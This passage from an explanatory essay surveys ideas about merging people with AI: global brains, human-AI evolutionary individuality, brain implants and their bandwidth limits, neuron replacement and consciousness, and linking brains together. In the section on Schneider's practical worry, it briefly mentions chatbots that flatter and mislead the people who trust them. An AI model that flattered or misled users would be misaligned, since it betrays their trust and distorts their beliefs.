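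Whether the phone is part of its owner's mind is a separate question. Schneider doubts that merely using a laptop would make it part of someone's thinking, though she believes a well-integrated brain implant could be. Her argument doesn't depend on the answer, because a person might contribute to a global brain even if all their own thinking took place inside their head.

Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, distinguishes five levels of connection between a person and an AI system. The phone examples here are only illustrations:

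| Level | What it requires | How a phone might reach it | Shi's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental use | The person could stop using the AI without changing their mental habits | Looking up a word | Current tools |
| Cognitive scaffolding | The AI reliably supports thinking that the person still directs | Finding the way with a map app | Common today |
| Recurrent functional coupling | Each side regularly shapes what the other does next | A feed that adapts to its reader | Emerging |
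| Partial informational integration | The pair's state depends on a shared history, with some correction of errors | An assistant with years of joint records | Possible |
| Constitutive cognitive integration | Person and AI jointly maintain and revise representations that both can use across many kinds of thought | No phone does this | Not established |

Schneider's d-nodes need only reach the third level. The fifth level is closer to what "brain" suggests, because the person and the machine would share some of the thinking. Shi notes that dependence alone isn't enough. A navigation system can remain an external aid even for someone who can't find their way without it.

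Schneider does not claim that a global brain would be conscious, and she says she isn't attributing feelings or self-awareness to it. Earlier writers often expected a self-aware planetary mind. Even her autonomous global brain doesn't need beliefs or desires in the philosophical sense. Her conclusion is about membership in a network, which sometimes pursues goals.

Her practical worry also holds if she is wrong about membership, because what she fears could happen to someone who is only a user. People may trust chatbots that flatter and mislead them, and companies may use what they learn about each person to manipulate that person. A person connected to several overlapping networks may not know which one is influencing their beliefs.

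### A new kind of evolutionary individual

Schneider says that global brains change through market forces, costs and regulation rather than by Darwinian selection. The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg, however, argue in a 2025 article that people and AI could become an integrated evolutionary individual, a unit on which natural selection acts as a whole. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) reproduces the opening of their article.

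Separate units have joined into larger wholes before in the history of life. Genes joined to form chromosomes, complex cells began when two ancient microbes combined, and single cells gave rise to animals. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists some early signs of a similar change. AI systems already influence which partners people meet and what jobs and education they get. People train AI systems, which then affect how people behave, and living without these systems may become increasingly hard.

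These signs show growing dependence, but dependence isn't enough. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* points out that the members of a society can become unable to live without one another while the society itself still has no offspring. According to Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, combinations of people and AI would also have to differ from one another, reproduce as combinations, and pass on traits that affect their success. He considers three ways this might happen.

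In the first, a lasting AI system influences which people have children but never reproduces, even if companies retrain it many times. Rainey says that such a system remains largely outside full Darwinian individuality, although it might prepare the way for a transition. This is a serious problem for treating a global brain as an evolutionary individual, because selection needs a population of competing variants and there are only enough people for one global brain. Small groups are better candidates. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a proposal that human tribes, each with its own culture, became a primitive kind of higher-level organism more than half a million years ago.

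The second possibility is that AI systems reproduce and evolve by themselves, then form partnerships with people, as different species do in symbiosis. The interests of people and AI systems might diverge, so each side would need a way to choose its partners or punish those that cheated.

In the third, children inherit AI from their parents. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, proposes that algorithms from the parents' devices could pass to their children's devices. Suppose Marta and Jonas each have an AI assistant that has learned how to organise their lives, and their daughter receives a new assistant made from both. If assistants differ between families, and some help families raise more children, natural selection can act on the people and their assistants together, even if the software isn't encoded in anyone's DNA.

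Copying the assistant would be easy, but starting natural selection would be harder. The daughter's assistant would have to resemble her parents' assistants more than the neighbours'. If both families rent the same model and its maker updates every copy, most of the inherited difference disappears. The families' private records might still differ, but for selection to act on those differences, they would have to affect how many children people had. Human generations also take decades, while software changes every few months. Rainey called some of these transitions "imminently realizable" in 2023. That may be true of the rule that children inherit an assistant, but adaptation by natural selection would probably take centuries.

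Companies could make the process much faster, because natural selection could act on them without waiting for a new human generation. Rainey imagines a firm that stores its knowledge, training and decision-making in a portable AI system. The firm copies the system to a new site, which recruits new staff and works much as the old one did. Burger chains already do something similar with manuals. Competition would favour firms that produced successful copies, and employees might keep their jobs only if they followed the system's decisions.

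Even if a combination of people and AI became one evolutionary individual, it would not necessarily think as one. Shi argues that many biological collectives evolve as units without having a mind of their own. But the people in it could still lose autonomy, as parts usually do when a larger individual evolves. For example, one of the two microbes that formed the complex cell became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up in a similar position, even though they created AI. In a scenario described by the Max Planck Institute, humans provide reproduction and energy while AI handles information.

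Hochberg doesn't think such a transition would necessarily be threatening, since earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of life. Teilhard was similarly encouraged by the way cells form a body. But a person might mind losing autonomy in a way that a mitochondrion presumably doesn't.

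## Merging people with AI through brain implants

A global brain would connect most people to AI through phones and screens. Some technologists expect a closer connection, inside the skull.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, would enter the brain through its capillaries and communicate with its neurons. The artificial part of human intelligence would then grow until it far exceeded the biological part. He predicted that a profound change, which he called the singularity, would follow in 2045. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps that date. He expects that in the 2030s nanobots will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, to simulated neurons in the cloud, so that people do some of their thinking on distant computers.

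Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, uses the word "merge" much more broadly. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, he wrote that merging had already begun, because phones told people what to do and social media feeds determined how they felt. He thought it could continue with electrodes in the brain, or everyone could simply become close friends with a chatbot. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because he expected conflict between two species that both wanted to be dominant. In 2025 he was still writing that "the merge happens slowly", according to TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*. By May 2026 his tone had changed, and he was promising tools to "augment and elevate people", which The Nation (2026) contrasts with the older essay.

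Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, is mainly concerned with speed. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024), quotes his explanation that Neuralink exists to create a high-bandwidth interface so that people can be "symbiotic with AI". He said fingers are "just too slow".

These forecasts describe three different relationships:

- Dependence on AI tools, which Altman already saw in 2017. The tool stays outside the body and works through the eyes, ears and fingers.
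- A fast link to AI, which Musk wants. Signals pass directly between brain and computer, but the person and the AI might still think separately, like two people with a very good telephone line.
- AI doing part of a person's thinking, which Kurzweil predicts. The AI would be an exocortex, and some of the person's thoughts would take place in it.

In January 2024, Noland Arbaugh became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, eight years after an accident paralysed him from the neck down. *The Merge*, a magazine profile by Vance that shares its title with Altman's essay, describes AI "fused right into his brain". The implant gave Arbaugh a way to move a cursor without the stick he used to hold in his mouth. Software interprets the movements he intends, but he still decides where the cursor should go. He is closer to the opposite case from someone who has no implant but depends on a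 chatbot to plan the day.

### What implants can do in late 2026

Neuralink's device sits in the skull. A robot threads the device's fine, flexible wires into the motor cortex, which controls movement. The wires carry 1,024 electrodes that record the activity of nearby neurons.

Musk had promised high-volume production and almost entirely automated surgery in 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*, but the company's trials remained small that year. Neuralink had 21 participants in January, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which compiles the company's announcements. In November the company said that it had worked with more than 30, and that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved its first pivotal trial, the kind of late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. The implant is still experimental, as Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s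 Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

Engineers usually measure cursor control in bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. By Neuralink's own figures, able-bodied people average 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, several participants have reached this range, and one passed 10 in his first week. Such rates depend on the scoring method, and *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* puts ordinary mouse use at about 5 to 6 bits per second.

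Implants also let people write and speak. Two paralysed people in the BrainGate research programme typed at up to 22 words a minute, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, and Neuralink reports up to 40 words a minute for people who imagine moving their fingers. Speech implants are faster. Casey Harrell has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and has used a speech implant at home for two years. UC Davis Health (2026) reports that he has communicated more than 183,000 sentences with it, at an average of 56 words a minute. He rated 92% of the sentences as accurate or mostly correct. In controlled tests with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the system got over 99% of words right.

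Harrell's implant has 256 electrodes, a quarter of Neuralink's number, so the number of electrodes is a poor predictor of how fast someone will communicate. In *Think Fast*, the implant company Paradromics claims a rate of more than 200 bits a second for its device, on a benchmark the company designed. This is the interface's rate, and it doesn't show that a person could express 200 bits of thought in a second.

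Writing to the brain is much less advanced than reading from it. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026), a review of how far faster interfaces could help people, describes electrical stimulation that produced sensations of touch and improved a user's control of a robotic arm. Doctors also use stimulation to treat epilepsy and Parkinson's disease, but this alters abnormal brain activity without sending the brain information. In January 2026 Musk said that Neuralink was ready to launch Blindsight, an implant meant to restore some vision to blind people, once regulators approved it. He expected the vision to be low resolution at first, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants*.

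Nobody has shown that an implant can write a fact or a train of thought into a person. Jiang doubts that one could write in a physical skill such as piano playing, which depends on the pianist's hand size, muscle strength, expectations of what she will hear and way of correcting mistakes. If a device copied her brain activity into someone else, that activity would have to suit a different body. Stimulation might still help the other person learn faster. Jiang leaves open whether factual or abstract knowledge would be easier to write.

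Altman also co-founded Merge Labs, a company that wants to connect brains to AI without implanted electrodes. The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* reports that the company announced $252 million of initial funding in January 2026, some of it from OpenAI. According to Inc. Russia, the company wants to use molecules and ultrasound to interact with billions of neurons. Infobae's *Nueva startup de Sam Altman de tecnología cerebral con chips* (2026) says Merge Labs plans to read the brain indirectly, through changes in blood flow. This could spare people surgery and cover far more of the brain than wires can. But blood flow responds a second or more after neurons fire, a serious handicap for a fast link. The molecules might provide a quicker signal if they can signal neural activity directly.

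### Would a faster wire speed up thought?

Musk's argument assumes that people think much faster than they can speak or type. If so, an implant that bypasses the mouth and fingers could let them communicate faster. Zheng and Meister dispute that assumption, estimating that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits a second and that thinking is no faster.

Their simplest example is a typist. A very good one types 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters a word, that is 10 characters a second. Readers of English can often guess the next letter, so each character carries only about one bit on average. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits a second. Small differences in how hard she strikes the keys don't count, because they don't change the text.

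Slow fingers could explain that result, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, taking in roughly 12 bits a second, and then solved it in about 7 seconds. If his hands had been the bottleneck, studying should have taken a far smaller share of the time.

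Zheng and Meister collected estimates for many other activities:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

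The spread of estimates shows that 10 bits a second is only a rough figure. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) found that people could select and prioritise information at only 3 to 4 bits a second. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle puts perception and behaviour below 50 bits a second, even though he runs the brain-implant company Paradromics and has reason to hope for a higher figure.

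If these estimates are right, a faster connection between brain and computer would soon stop helping. Zheng and Meister predict that with an implant Musk would communicate with his computer at about 10 bits a second, and they suggest that he use a telephone instead. Present implants could still improve. By the measure used for the typist, Harrell's 56 words a minute is nearly 5 bits a second, and a comfortable speaking rate of 160 words a minute is about 13. An implant that matched ordinary speech would let Harrell communicate as fast as other people, but it wouldn't make him think faster than they do.

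A direct link can also save time without carrying more information. *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (2025) reports that a paralysed man with an implant reacted faster in a braking task than 18 of 20 able-bodied people. In a simpler test he was also faster than the group as a whole, although the group was more accurate. His signals did not have to travel through an arm or leg. That could matter to a driver, but it saves only a fraction of a second on each action and does not shorten the time spent deciding what to do.

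### What the estimate leaves out

People take in far more than 10 bits a second through their senses. The eye's 6 million cone cells, which detect colour, can each transmit about 270 bits a second, or about 1.6 billion in total. An AI system might seem able to use a channel this wide to send large amounts of information into the brain.

The brain discards most of the information it receives. *The restless brain* estimates that about 10 billion bits a second reach the retina, a million leave it, 10,000 reach the first stage of the visual cortex, and 100 or fewer reach conscious awareness. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve much higher, at up to 100 million bits a second, but they find the same narrowing. Working memory is also limited, and Schneider notes that it holds only about three to seven chunks at once. Healthy eyes already supply data very quickly, and an implant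 that supplied more raw data would face the same narrowing deeper in the brain.

The estimate also ignores much of what the brain does without conscious attention. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings "airtight" for conscious tasks but said that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). That possibility is a good reason to build implants with more channels for people who need to control a robotic arm, which has to adjust its grip and speed continuously, but a weaker reason to expect faster thought, because the additional processing is unconscious.

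A more promising reply for Musk is that an implant could read brain states before the brain narrows them down to an action. Someone choosing a word may have several candidates half prepared, along with a feeling that one of them is wrong, but they say only the word they choose. Jiang lists competing plans, error signals and shifts of attention among the things a better implant might detect. The faint impression that Ruth, the imaginary radiologist, shared with Idris would be one such state.

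Jiang replies that a brain state a computer can decode is not necessarily something the person has expressed. A speech implant has to distinguish words the user wants to say from words the user is reading, imagining or holding back. The user therefore has to select or confirm what goes out, which takes time. This requirement is surely right for dictation, since few people would want an implant to send words they had decided not to say. It is less convincing if the aim is for AI to do part of a person's thinking. Regions of a brain constantly exchange signals without conscious approval, and an exocortex would presumably do the same, so people would lose the chance to approve which signals leave their brains.

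No one knows how much an implant could gain in this way. Every rate in the table was measured from what people did or remembered, so the measurements would miss any faster stream of thought that affected neither. Jiang accepts that the size of any such stream is an open empirical question, but gives a reason to doubt that it is vastly faster than behaviour. Mammal brains differ several thousandfold in volume, yet their main rhythms have similar frequencies. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki suggests that muscles may constrain these frequencies, because commands have to reach them at the right moment. This argument is speculative, and it gives more reason to doubt faster thoughts than to doubt many thoughts at once.

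AI could also make a great difference through a slow channel. Suppose a chess player is considering a rook sacrifice. Even grandmasters examine possible moves one at a time, as Zheng and Meister note. An AI system reads which move she has in mind, analyses millions of continuations and sends back a warning. With about 35 legal moves to choose from, naming one takes roughly 5 bits, and the warning takes one more. Those few bits could decide the game because of the analysis the AI does before it replies. But an earpiece would do almost as well as an implant, so the example supports the value of AI tools much more strongly than the value of surgery.

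### When chips replace brain tissue

The bandwidth problem matters less for Kurzweil's forecast, because he wants to add new thinking capacity outside the brain, not just send messages faster. Chalmers goes further and thinks that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to give up their biological core entirely. Both proposals raise the question of whether the artificial parts would be conscious.

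Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that chips might not support consciousness even if they process information well. This becomes a danger when chips replace the parts of the brain that support conscious experience. Someone who replaced enough of those parts might lose some or all of their experience while becoming more intelligent. An implant that only records from neurons, as Neuralink's does, does not pose this danger because it leaves the brain tissue in place.

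Chalmers argues that replacing a person's neurons with chips would not end their consciousness, provided the chips are good enough. Suppose tiny devices replace Ruth's neurons one at a time, and each device responds to every input exactly as the old neuron did. Her behaviour never changes, but her consciousness could disappear suddenly, fade gradually or persist throughout.

If her consciousness disappeared suddenly, a single replacement would have switched it off. Surgeons could divide that replacement into smaller steps, and then divide the decisive step again. Eventually a single neuron, or part of one, would have to make the difference between full consciousness and none, which is very hard to believe.

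If Ruth's consciousness faded instead, she might see only in black and white halfway through. Yet she would still describe every colour correctly and sincerely insist that nothing had changed, because the devices would produce the same behaviour as before. She would be badly wrong about her own experience while reasoning perfectly well. Chalmers finds this implausible too, and concludes that her consciousness would most likely persist.

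People can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients who go blind after brain damage insist that they can see. But those patients invent what they claim to see and walk into furniture, whereas Ruth would be wrong only about her experience. The comparison weakens Chalmers's argument a little but doesn't defeat it.

A greater limitation is that the argument covers only perfect substitutes. Chalmers concedes that these may be impossible if neurons do something that no computer can simulate. Schneider adds that engineers may never build them, even if the laws of nature allow it, and that the AI people do build probably won't work like a brain. The limitation matters especially for anyone who wants to improve their mind. A chip that makes Ruth think faster does not respond exactly as her neurons did, so the argument no longer guarantees that her experience survives the change. One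 could first replace her neurons with duplicates and then speed up the whole system, but that is uploading, which raises the separate question of whether she would still be the same person.

Schneider proposes an experiment to test whether a chip can support conscious experience. Surgeons would replace a small part of the brain involved in conscious experience with a chip, and the patient would report whether anything was missing, such as part of the visual field. A reported loss would be evidence against that chip, though another design might work. A report that nothing was missing would be harder to interpret. If the chip sent the rest of the brain the same signals as the old tissue, the patient would say that nothing had changed whether or not it was true. Chalmers expects that people would stop worrying about this once they had friends with partly artificial brains who behaved normally.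 He may be right, but he admits that it would still be logically possible for everyone to be mistaken.

To get around the problem, Schneider has also suggested making enhancements from brain organoids, which are small clusters of living neural tissue grown from stem cells. If consciousness depends on something that only living neurons have, these enhancements could have it too. The tissue would still have to connect with the rest of the brain in the right way, because living cells don't automatically become part of someone's experience. It would also need nutrients, and nobody could copy it or speed it up like software. A person enhanced this way might keep their consciousness but would give up much of the speed that made merging with AI attractive.

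## Joining one brain to another

An implant can connect a person's brain to another brain as well as to a computer. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick band of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. In *Coalescing Minds*, the computer scientists Sotala and Valpola (2012) proposed doing the reverse by joining two people's brains with a similar artificial band, which might merge their minds into one.

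They call this mind coalescence. In its fullest form, whatever either person can consciously recall becomes available to both.

Sotala and Valpola illustrate the appeal of joining minds with an economist and a physicist. Suppose a phenomenon in economics resembles one in physics, but only someone who knows both subjects deeply would notice. The physicist could explain the relevant physics, but neither knows which part is relevant. If their minds were joined, they might notice the resemblance. Coalescence might also reduce free riding, because people with shared desires have less reason to leave the work to others.

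### Three routes to coalescence

The simplest way to merge two minds is to connect their brains directly. Sotala and Valpola expect this to produce one mind with one focus of attention, because they think two conscious thought processes in the same brain tissue would interfere with each other. If someone later removed the link, there would be two minds again, and neither could access the other's memories. While still joined, the pair would have to pass on whatever they wanted to keep.

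They prefer to connect people through exocortices, which are artificial extensions of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Each person first receives an exocortex and learns to think with it, and engineers then connect the exocortices to each other. An exocortex could keep several patterns of activity apart, so each person could have a separate train of thought while drawing on a common store of memories. It might also gradually take over as the biological brain aged, until the person existed mostly or entirely in the device.

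The remaining route is to upload both people first. If one computer emulated the brains of Albert and Bob, adding a connection between one of Albert's neurons and one of Bob's might be no different from adding one within Albert's brain. Sotala and Valpola suspected that exocortices would arrive before full uploading.

### How two brains could share attention

Any of these links would need a way to make two brains attend to the same thing. Sotala and Valpola rely on biased competition, a theory of attention that the neuroscientists Robert Desimone and John Duncan proposed in 1995. Each area of the cortex responds mainly to its own input, such as signals from the eyes. When the input is ambiguous, several interpretations compete, and signals from other areas help one of them win. Because the areas influence one another, they tend to settle on the same object.

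Suppose Ruth, one of the two imaginary radiologists, is looking at a grey patch that could be a tumour or a blood vessel seen end-on. Her visual cortex gives some support to each interpretation. Idris remembers a tumour in that spot, and signals from his cortex make hers favour the tumour. Her cortex then sends back signals that strengthen the same interpretation in his, and soon both are attending to a tumour.

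If Idris is wrong, Ruth is now wrong too, so uniting their attention costs them the benefit of a second reading.

The strength of the signal also matters. According to the account Sotala and Valpola follow, a stimulus that does not influence neighbouring areas never reaches awareness. One that activates neighbouring areas but not the wider cortex can be reported immediately afterwards but is then forgotten. Only activity across the whole cortex leaves a lasting memory. A link that carries only a weak signal might therefore nudge Ruth's judgement without giving her anything she could remember or question.

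Even a thick link would not work right away. A pulse from Idris's brain carries no label, so Ruth's cortex has to learn what it predicts. If certain pulses tend to arrive when both of them are looking at a tumour, her neurons can gradually start responding to those pulses as signs of a tumour. Sotala and Valpola compare this with learning a skill or recovering from a brain injury, and expect it to take at least days and more likely months or years. They suggest a standard interface for exocortices, which people would learn once, like a language, and could then use with strangers.

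### Three assumptions about the cortex

The exocortex depends on three assumptions, and all of them now look less secure than the proposal needs.

One assumption is that the whole cortex runs on variations of a single algorithm, so engineers would not have to copy hundreds of different ones. Sotala and Valpola point to experiments in which surgeons rerouted signals from the eyes of young animals to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, which then developed visual responses. Neuroscientists still disagree about what such cases mean. In 2023 Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued that rewired and injured brains mostly use abilities the tissue already had. Sotala and Valpola also acknowledge that an adult who loses the area for colour vision does not regain the ability to see colour, whereas a young child probably would. The people who volunteer for a link would presumably be adults.

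They also assume that scientists already understand fairly well how the cortex produces attention and the processes underlying consciousness, though they set aside the question of why those processes feel like anything. Biased competition remains an influential theory of attention, but consciousness is much less settled. In 2025 a large collaboration published tests of two leading theories of consciousness on 256 people, and the results challenged both.

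The last assumption is that the cortex can already move information from one area to another, so that memories could migrate into an exocortex without the owner noticing. There is good evidence that new memories depend heavily on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and later rely more on the cortex. Researchers still dispute whether detailed memories ever become fully independent of the hippocampus. Either way, these transfers happen between tissues that developed together, so they are weak evidence that a memory would move into a machine.

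### Does cutting a brain in two make two minds?

Sotala and Valpola assume that severing the corpus callosum leaves two conscious minds, each with its own knowledge, preferences and attention. If so, restoring such a connection should turn two minds into one.

The classic experiments seem to support them. Each half of the brain, or hemisphere, sees the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left hemisphere controls speech. When researchers show a split-brain patient the word "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right, the patient reports seeing only "dog", but the left hand draws a fire. Neither hemisphere combines the words into "hot dog". *When Two Become One* (Zohny and Savulescu, 2024) describes a case in which researchers asked each hemisphere of a young patient what he wanted to be. The left chose draftsman and the right chose racing driver.

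Other results fit this picture poorly. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a joint review by researchers who disagree about the subject, notes that patients behave normally in company and say they feel unchanged by the operation. Most patients cannot say whether shapes on the two sides match, but they can report that something has appeared, and where, anywhere in the visual field, with either hand or in words. One patient matched pictures better when they appeared on the left and named them better when they appeared on the right, whether he answered with his left hand, his right hand or his voice. He seemed to have divided perception but unified control of his actions.

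de Haan and colleagues consider three explanations, which may all be partly true:

- Information crosses through deeper connections that the surgeon leaves intact.
- Each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side.
- The hemispheres cue each other through the body, for instance with tiny movements of the eyes or face.

Two people could learn to cue each other, as card partners do, but they share neither deep brain connections nor arms. If those are what keep a split-brain patient unified, a link between two people's cortices might leave out the most important part.

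A recent study favours the corpus callosum. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested three patients with a completely severed corpus callosum and a fourth, BT, whose surgeons had left about a centimetre of it at the back. In one test, the experimenter touched a finger on one hand and the patient had to indicate the same finger on the other. The three patients with complete cuts succeeded in 3 of 8, 4 of 30 and 0 of 3 trials, while BT succeeded in all 10.

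One of the three, TJ, insisted that she felt nothing when the experimenter put an object in her left hand. Yet when she responded with the same hand that was touched, she was right 26 times out of 26. Bekir and colleagues found no sign of the unified control reported in earlier work, and suggested that cueing could explain the earlier finding. All four patients still had their deeper connections, but only BT passed every test.

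There were few trials, the researchers did not register their plans in advance, and one patient with a complete cut did well with both hands on two of the tasks. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, by Santander, Bekir and colleagues, reports matching evidence from brain activity. Patients with some fibres left, even only a centimetre, kept widespread coordination between the hemispheres, while complete cuts disrupted it. The research team is largely the same, so this is not independent confirmation.

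These tests measure whether information crosses between the hemispheres, and a failure to share information does not prove that there are two conscious minds. De Haan and colleagues conclude that the evidence cannot yet settle whether there is one conscious agent or two. They suggest asking a patient to choose freely among four options and signal the choice by imagining a particular activity, while a scanner records each hemisphere separately. If the two hemispheres regularly chose differently, it would be hard to argue that the patient had only one mind.

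Even if the cut makes two minds, joining two brains might not reverse it. BT's hemispheres had spent 22 years learning to work together before his operation, and they then had almost six years to reorganise before the researchers first tested him. Bekir and colleagues mention similar patients who still had selective problems when other researchers tested them within six months of surgery. That supports the claim that links need time to become useful, but Ruth and Idris would start without any shared history.

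### How large the gap is

The corpus callosum, which connects the brain's two hemispheres, contains 200 to 250 million fibres. Sotala and Valpola guess that merging two minds would need a similar number of connections, and probably at least millions. They consider the remaining problem "merely one of scaling up" existing techniques.

In 2004 surgeons gave a paralysed man an implant with 96 electrodes. Neuralink's current implant has 1,024. One million is still almost a thousand times as many, and 200 million is about 195,000 times as many.

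BT's case suggests an intermediate target. The corpus callosum is roughly 10 centimetres long, so his remaining centimetre would contain about 20 million fibres if they were evenly spaced. They are not, so this is only a rough estimate.

The time needed depends on how quickly the number of connections doubles. Growing from 1,024 connections to a target of N takes log₂(N/1,024) doublings. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years over five decades. The growth from 96 electrodes in June 2004 to 1,024 in Neuralink's first human patient in January 2024 implies a doubling about every 5.7 years, although two devices are too few to establish a trend. The last column assumes a doubling every two years, roughly the pace of computer chips.

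| Target | Doublings needed | Years, doubling every 7 | Years, doubling every 5.7 | Years, doubling every 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 9.9 | 70 | 57 | 20 |
| 20 million | 14.3 | 100 | 81 | 29 |
| 200 million | 17.6 | 123 | 100 | 35 |

At the historical rate, researchers would not reach even the lowest target until the 2090s, though a new method could get them there sooner. In 2021 a team led by Alipasha Vaziri used a microscope to record about a million neurons at once in a mouse. But the neurons had to be genetically altered to glow, and the microscope could only record their activity, not change it.

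In other ways the table is too optimistic. Electrodes that record neural activity are much more advanced than those that stimulate it, and a two-way link needs both in each brain. A fibre in the corpus callosum ends on particular cells, while an electrode usually stimulates many neurons around its tip, so a million electrodes would be a poor substitute for a million fibres.

A link that carried only finished thoughts might need fewer connections, since Zheng and Meister estimate that people think at only about 10 bits a second. But biased competition takes place among interpretations that the brain has not yet narrowed down, and sharing those would need far more bandwidth.

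### Twins with a natural link

Krista and Tatiana Hogan are conjoined twins whose brains meet at the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays signals from the senses. According to Zohny and Savulescu, each twin can report what the other's eyes see and locate a touch on the other's body. Both react when one is hurt, and each can apparently move some limbs that the other's brain controls. They also say they can talk to each other silently.

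If these reports are accurate, the twins are the closest known example of what a brain-to-brain link is supposed to achieve. But Zohny and Savulescu know of no test of the silent conversations, and for the twins' connection they cite a 2011 magazine article by Susan Dominus. A basic test would be easy to design. An experimenter could show one twin a random series of pictures that the other can't see, then ask the other to name them. The experimenter would need to prevent whispers and small movements, since the twins have had a lifetime to learn each other's cues.

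The reports also suggest that people can share sensations without sharing tastes. Krista dislikes some foods that Tatiana is apparently happy to eat, and reacts when Tatiana eats them. The twins' brains have been connected since before birth, so we can infer little from their case about what would happen if two adults' brains were joined.

### Linked brains in the laboratory

In 2013 Miguel Nicolelis and his colleagues built simple links between the brains of pairs of rats. One rat saw a light that showed which of two levers to press. A computer turned the activity of its motor cortex into electrical pulses in the brain of the second rat, which had no light. The second rat chose correctly a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two years later the team linked the brains of four rats, and the group did as well as or better than single rats at tasks such as sorting patterns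 of stimulation.

Lyreskog and colleagues describe an experiment in which three monkeys moved a marker together to earn a treat. The marker moved in three dimensions, and each monkey's brain signals controlled only two of them, so none could complete the task alone. The monkeys did not know about one another. Lyreskog and colleagues argue that the monkeys nevertheless solved the problem as a collective, which challenges the usual philosophical view that people act together only if they intend to. A sceptic could answer that the computer combined their signals, and that each monkey was just learning to use an odd joystick.

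BrainNet, the 2019 experiment with the game like Tetris, connected people without surgery. The two Senders transmitted only a choice between "rotate" and "leave it". Each chose by looking at one of two lights flickering at different speeds, which produced a matching rhythm in the visual cortex. Electrodes on the scalp detected that rhythm. The Receiver's brain was then stimulated with a magnetic pulse, and the Receiver saw a flash for "rotate" and no flash for "leave it". The Senders could correct the Receiver in a second round.

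Each answer carries at most one bit, so two Senders in two rounds could send no more than four bits for each block. The researchers reported that five groups of three people made the right move 81% of the time. If both moves were right equally often and errors were equally likely in either direction, the information the Receiver's final choice gave about the correct move was

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

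where p is the accuracy. With p at 0.81, this comes to about 0.3 bits a block. Saying "rotate" aloud would have worked better.

When the BrainNet researchers made one Sender unreliable, Receivers learned to give more weight to the other, using only the flashes and the results. So people can learn which source to trust through a direct link, at least when each message is separate and they find out afterwards whether it was right. That would be harder if another person's signals blended into their own perception.

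### Kinds and degrees of merger

Lyreskog and colleagues classify technologies for collective minds on two scales. One is how directly the technology acts on the brain. The other is how many ways information flows, from a single sender and receiver to a network in which everyone sends and receives. The corners of the resulting chart are four types:

- DigiMinds are indirect and have little flow in multiple directions. Group chats and other everyday communication tools belong here, and most of them probably do not amount to collective minds at all.
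- UniMinds connect a few brains directly. Most present brain-to-brain interfaces, including BrainNet, are of this type.
- NetMinds are indirect but connect many people in many directions. In "swarm" software, for example, an algorithm combines the judgements of hundreds of users into one decision that none of them may be able to explain.
- MacroMinds connect many brains directly and in all directions, with an AI system to organise the traffic. They are the least developed type.

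UniMinds and MacroMinds can each be weak, where people only collaborate, or strong, where a new joint entity appears. This distinction matters most for a merger, but neither scale measures it. A thousand people could exchange single bits directly in every direction and form a MacroMind on the chart, yet remain as separate as before.

Zohny and Savulescu propose eight factors that come closer to measuring how far two minds have merged. The table's last two columns apply these factors to BrainNet and the Hogan twins as an illustration.

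| Factor | What suggests a deeper merger | BrainNet | Hogan twins, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cognition | Each can use the other's thoughts and memories | A yes-or-no answer | Silent conversation, untested |
| Phenomenological connection | They share how experiences feel | None intended | Possible for sight, taste, touch and pain |
| Bandwidth | More information passes, and faster | At most four bits a block | Unknown |
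| Duration and stability | The link lasts and rarely fails | An experimental session | Lifelong |
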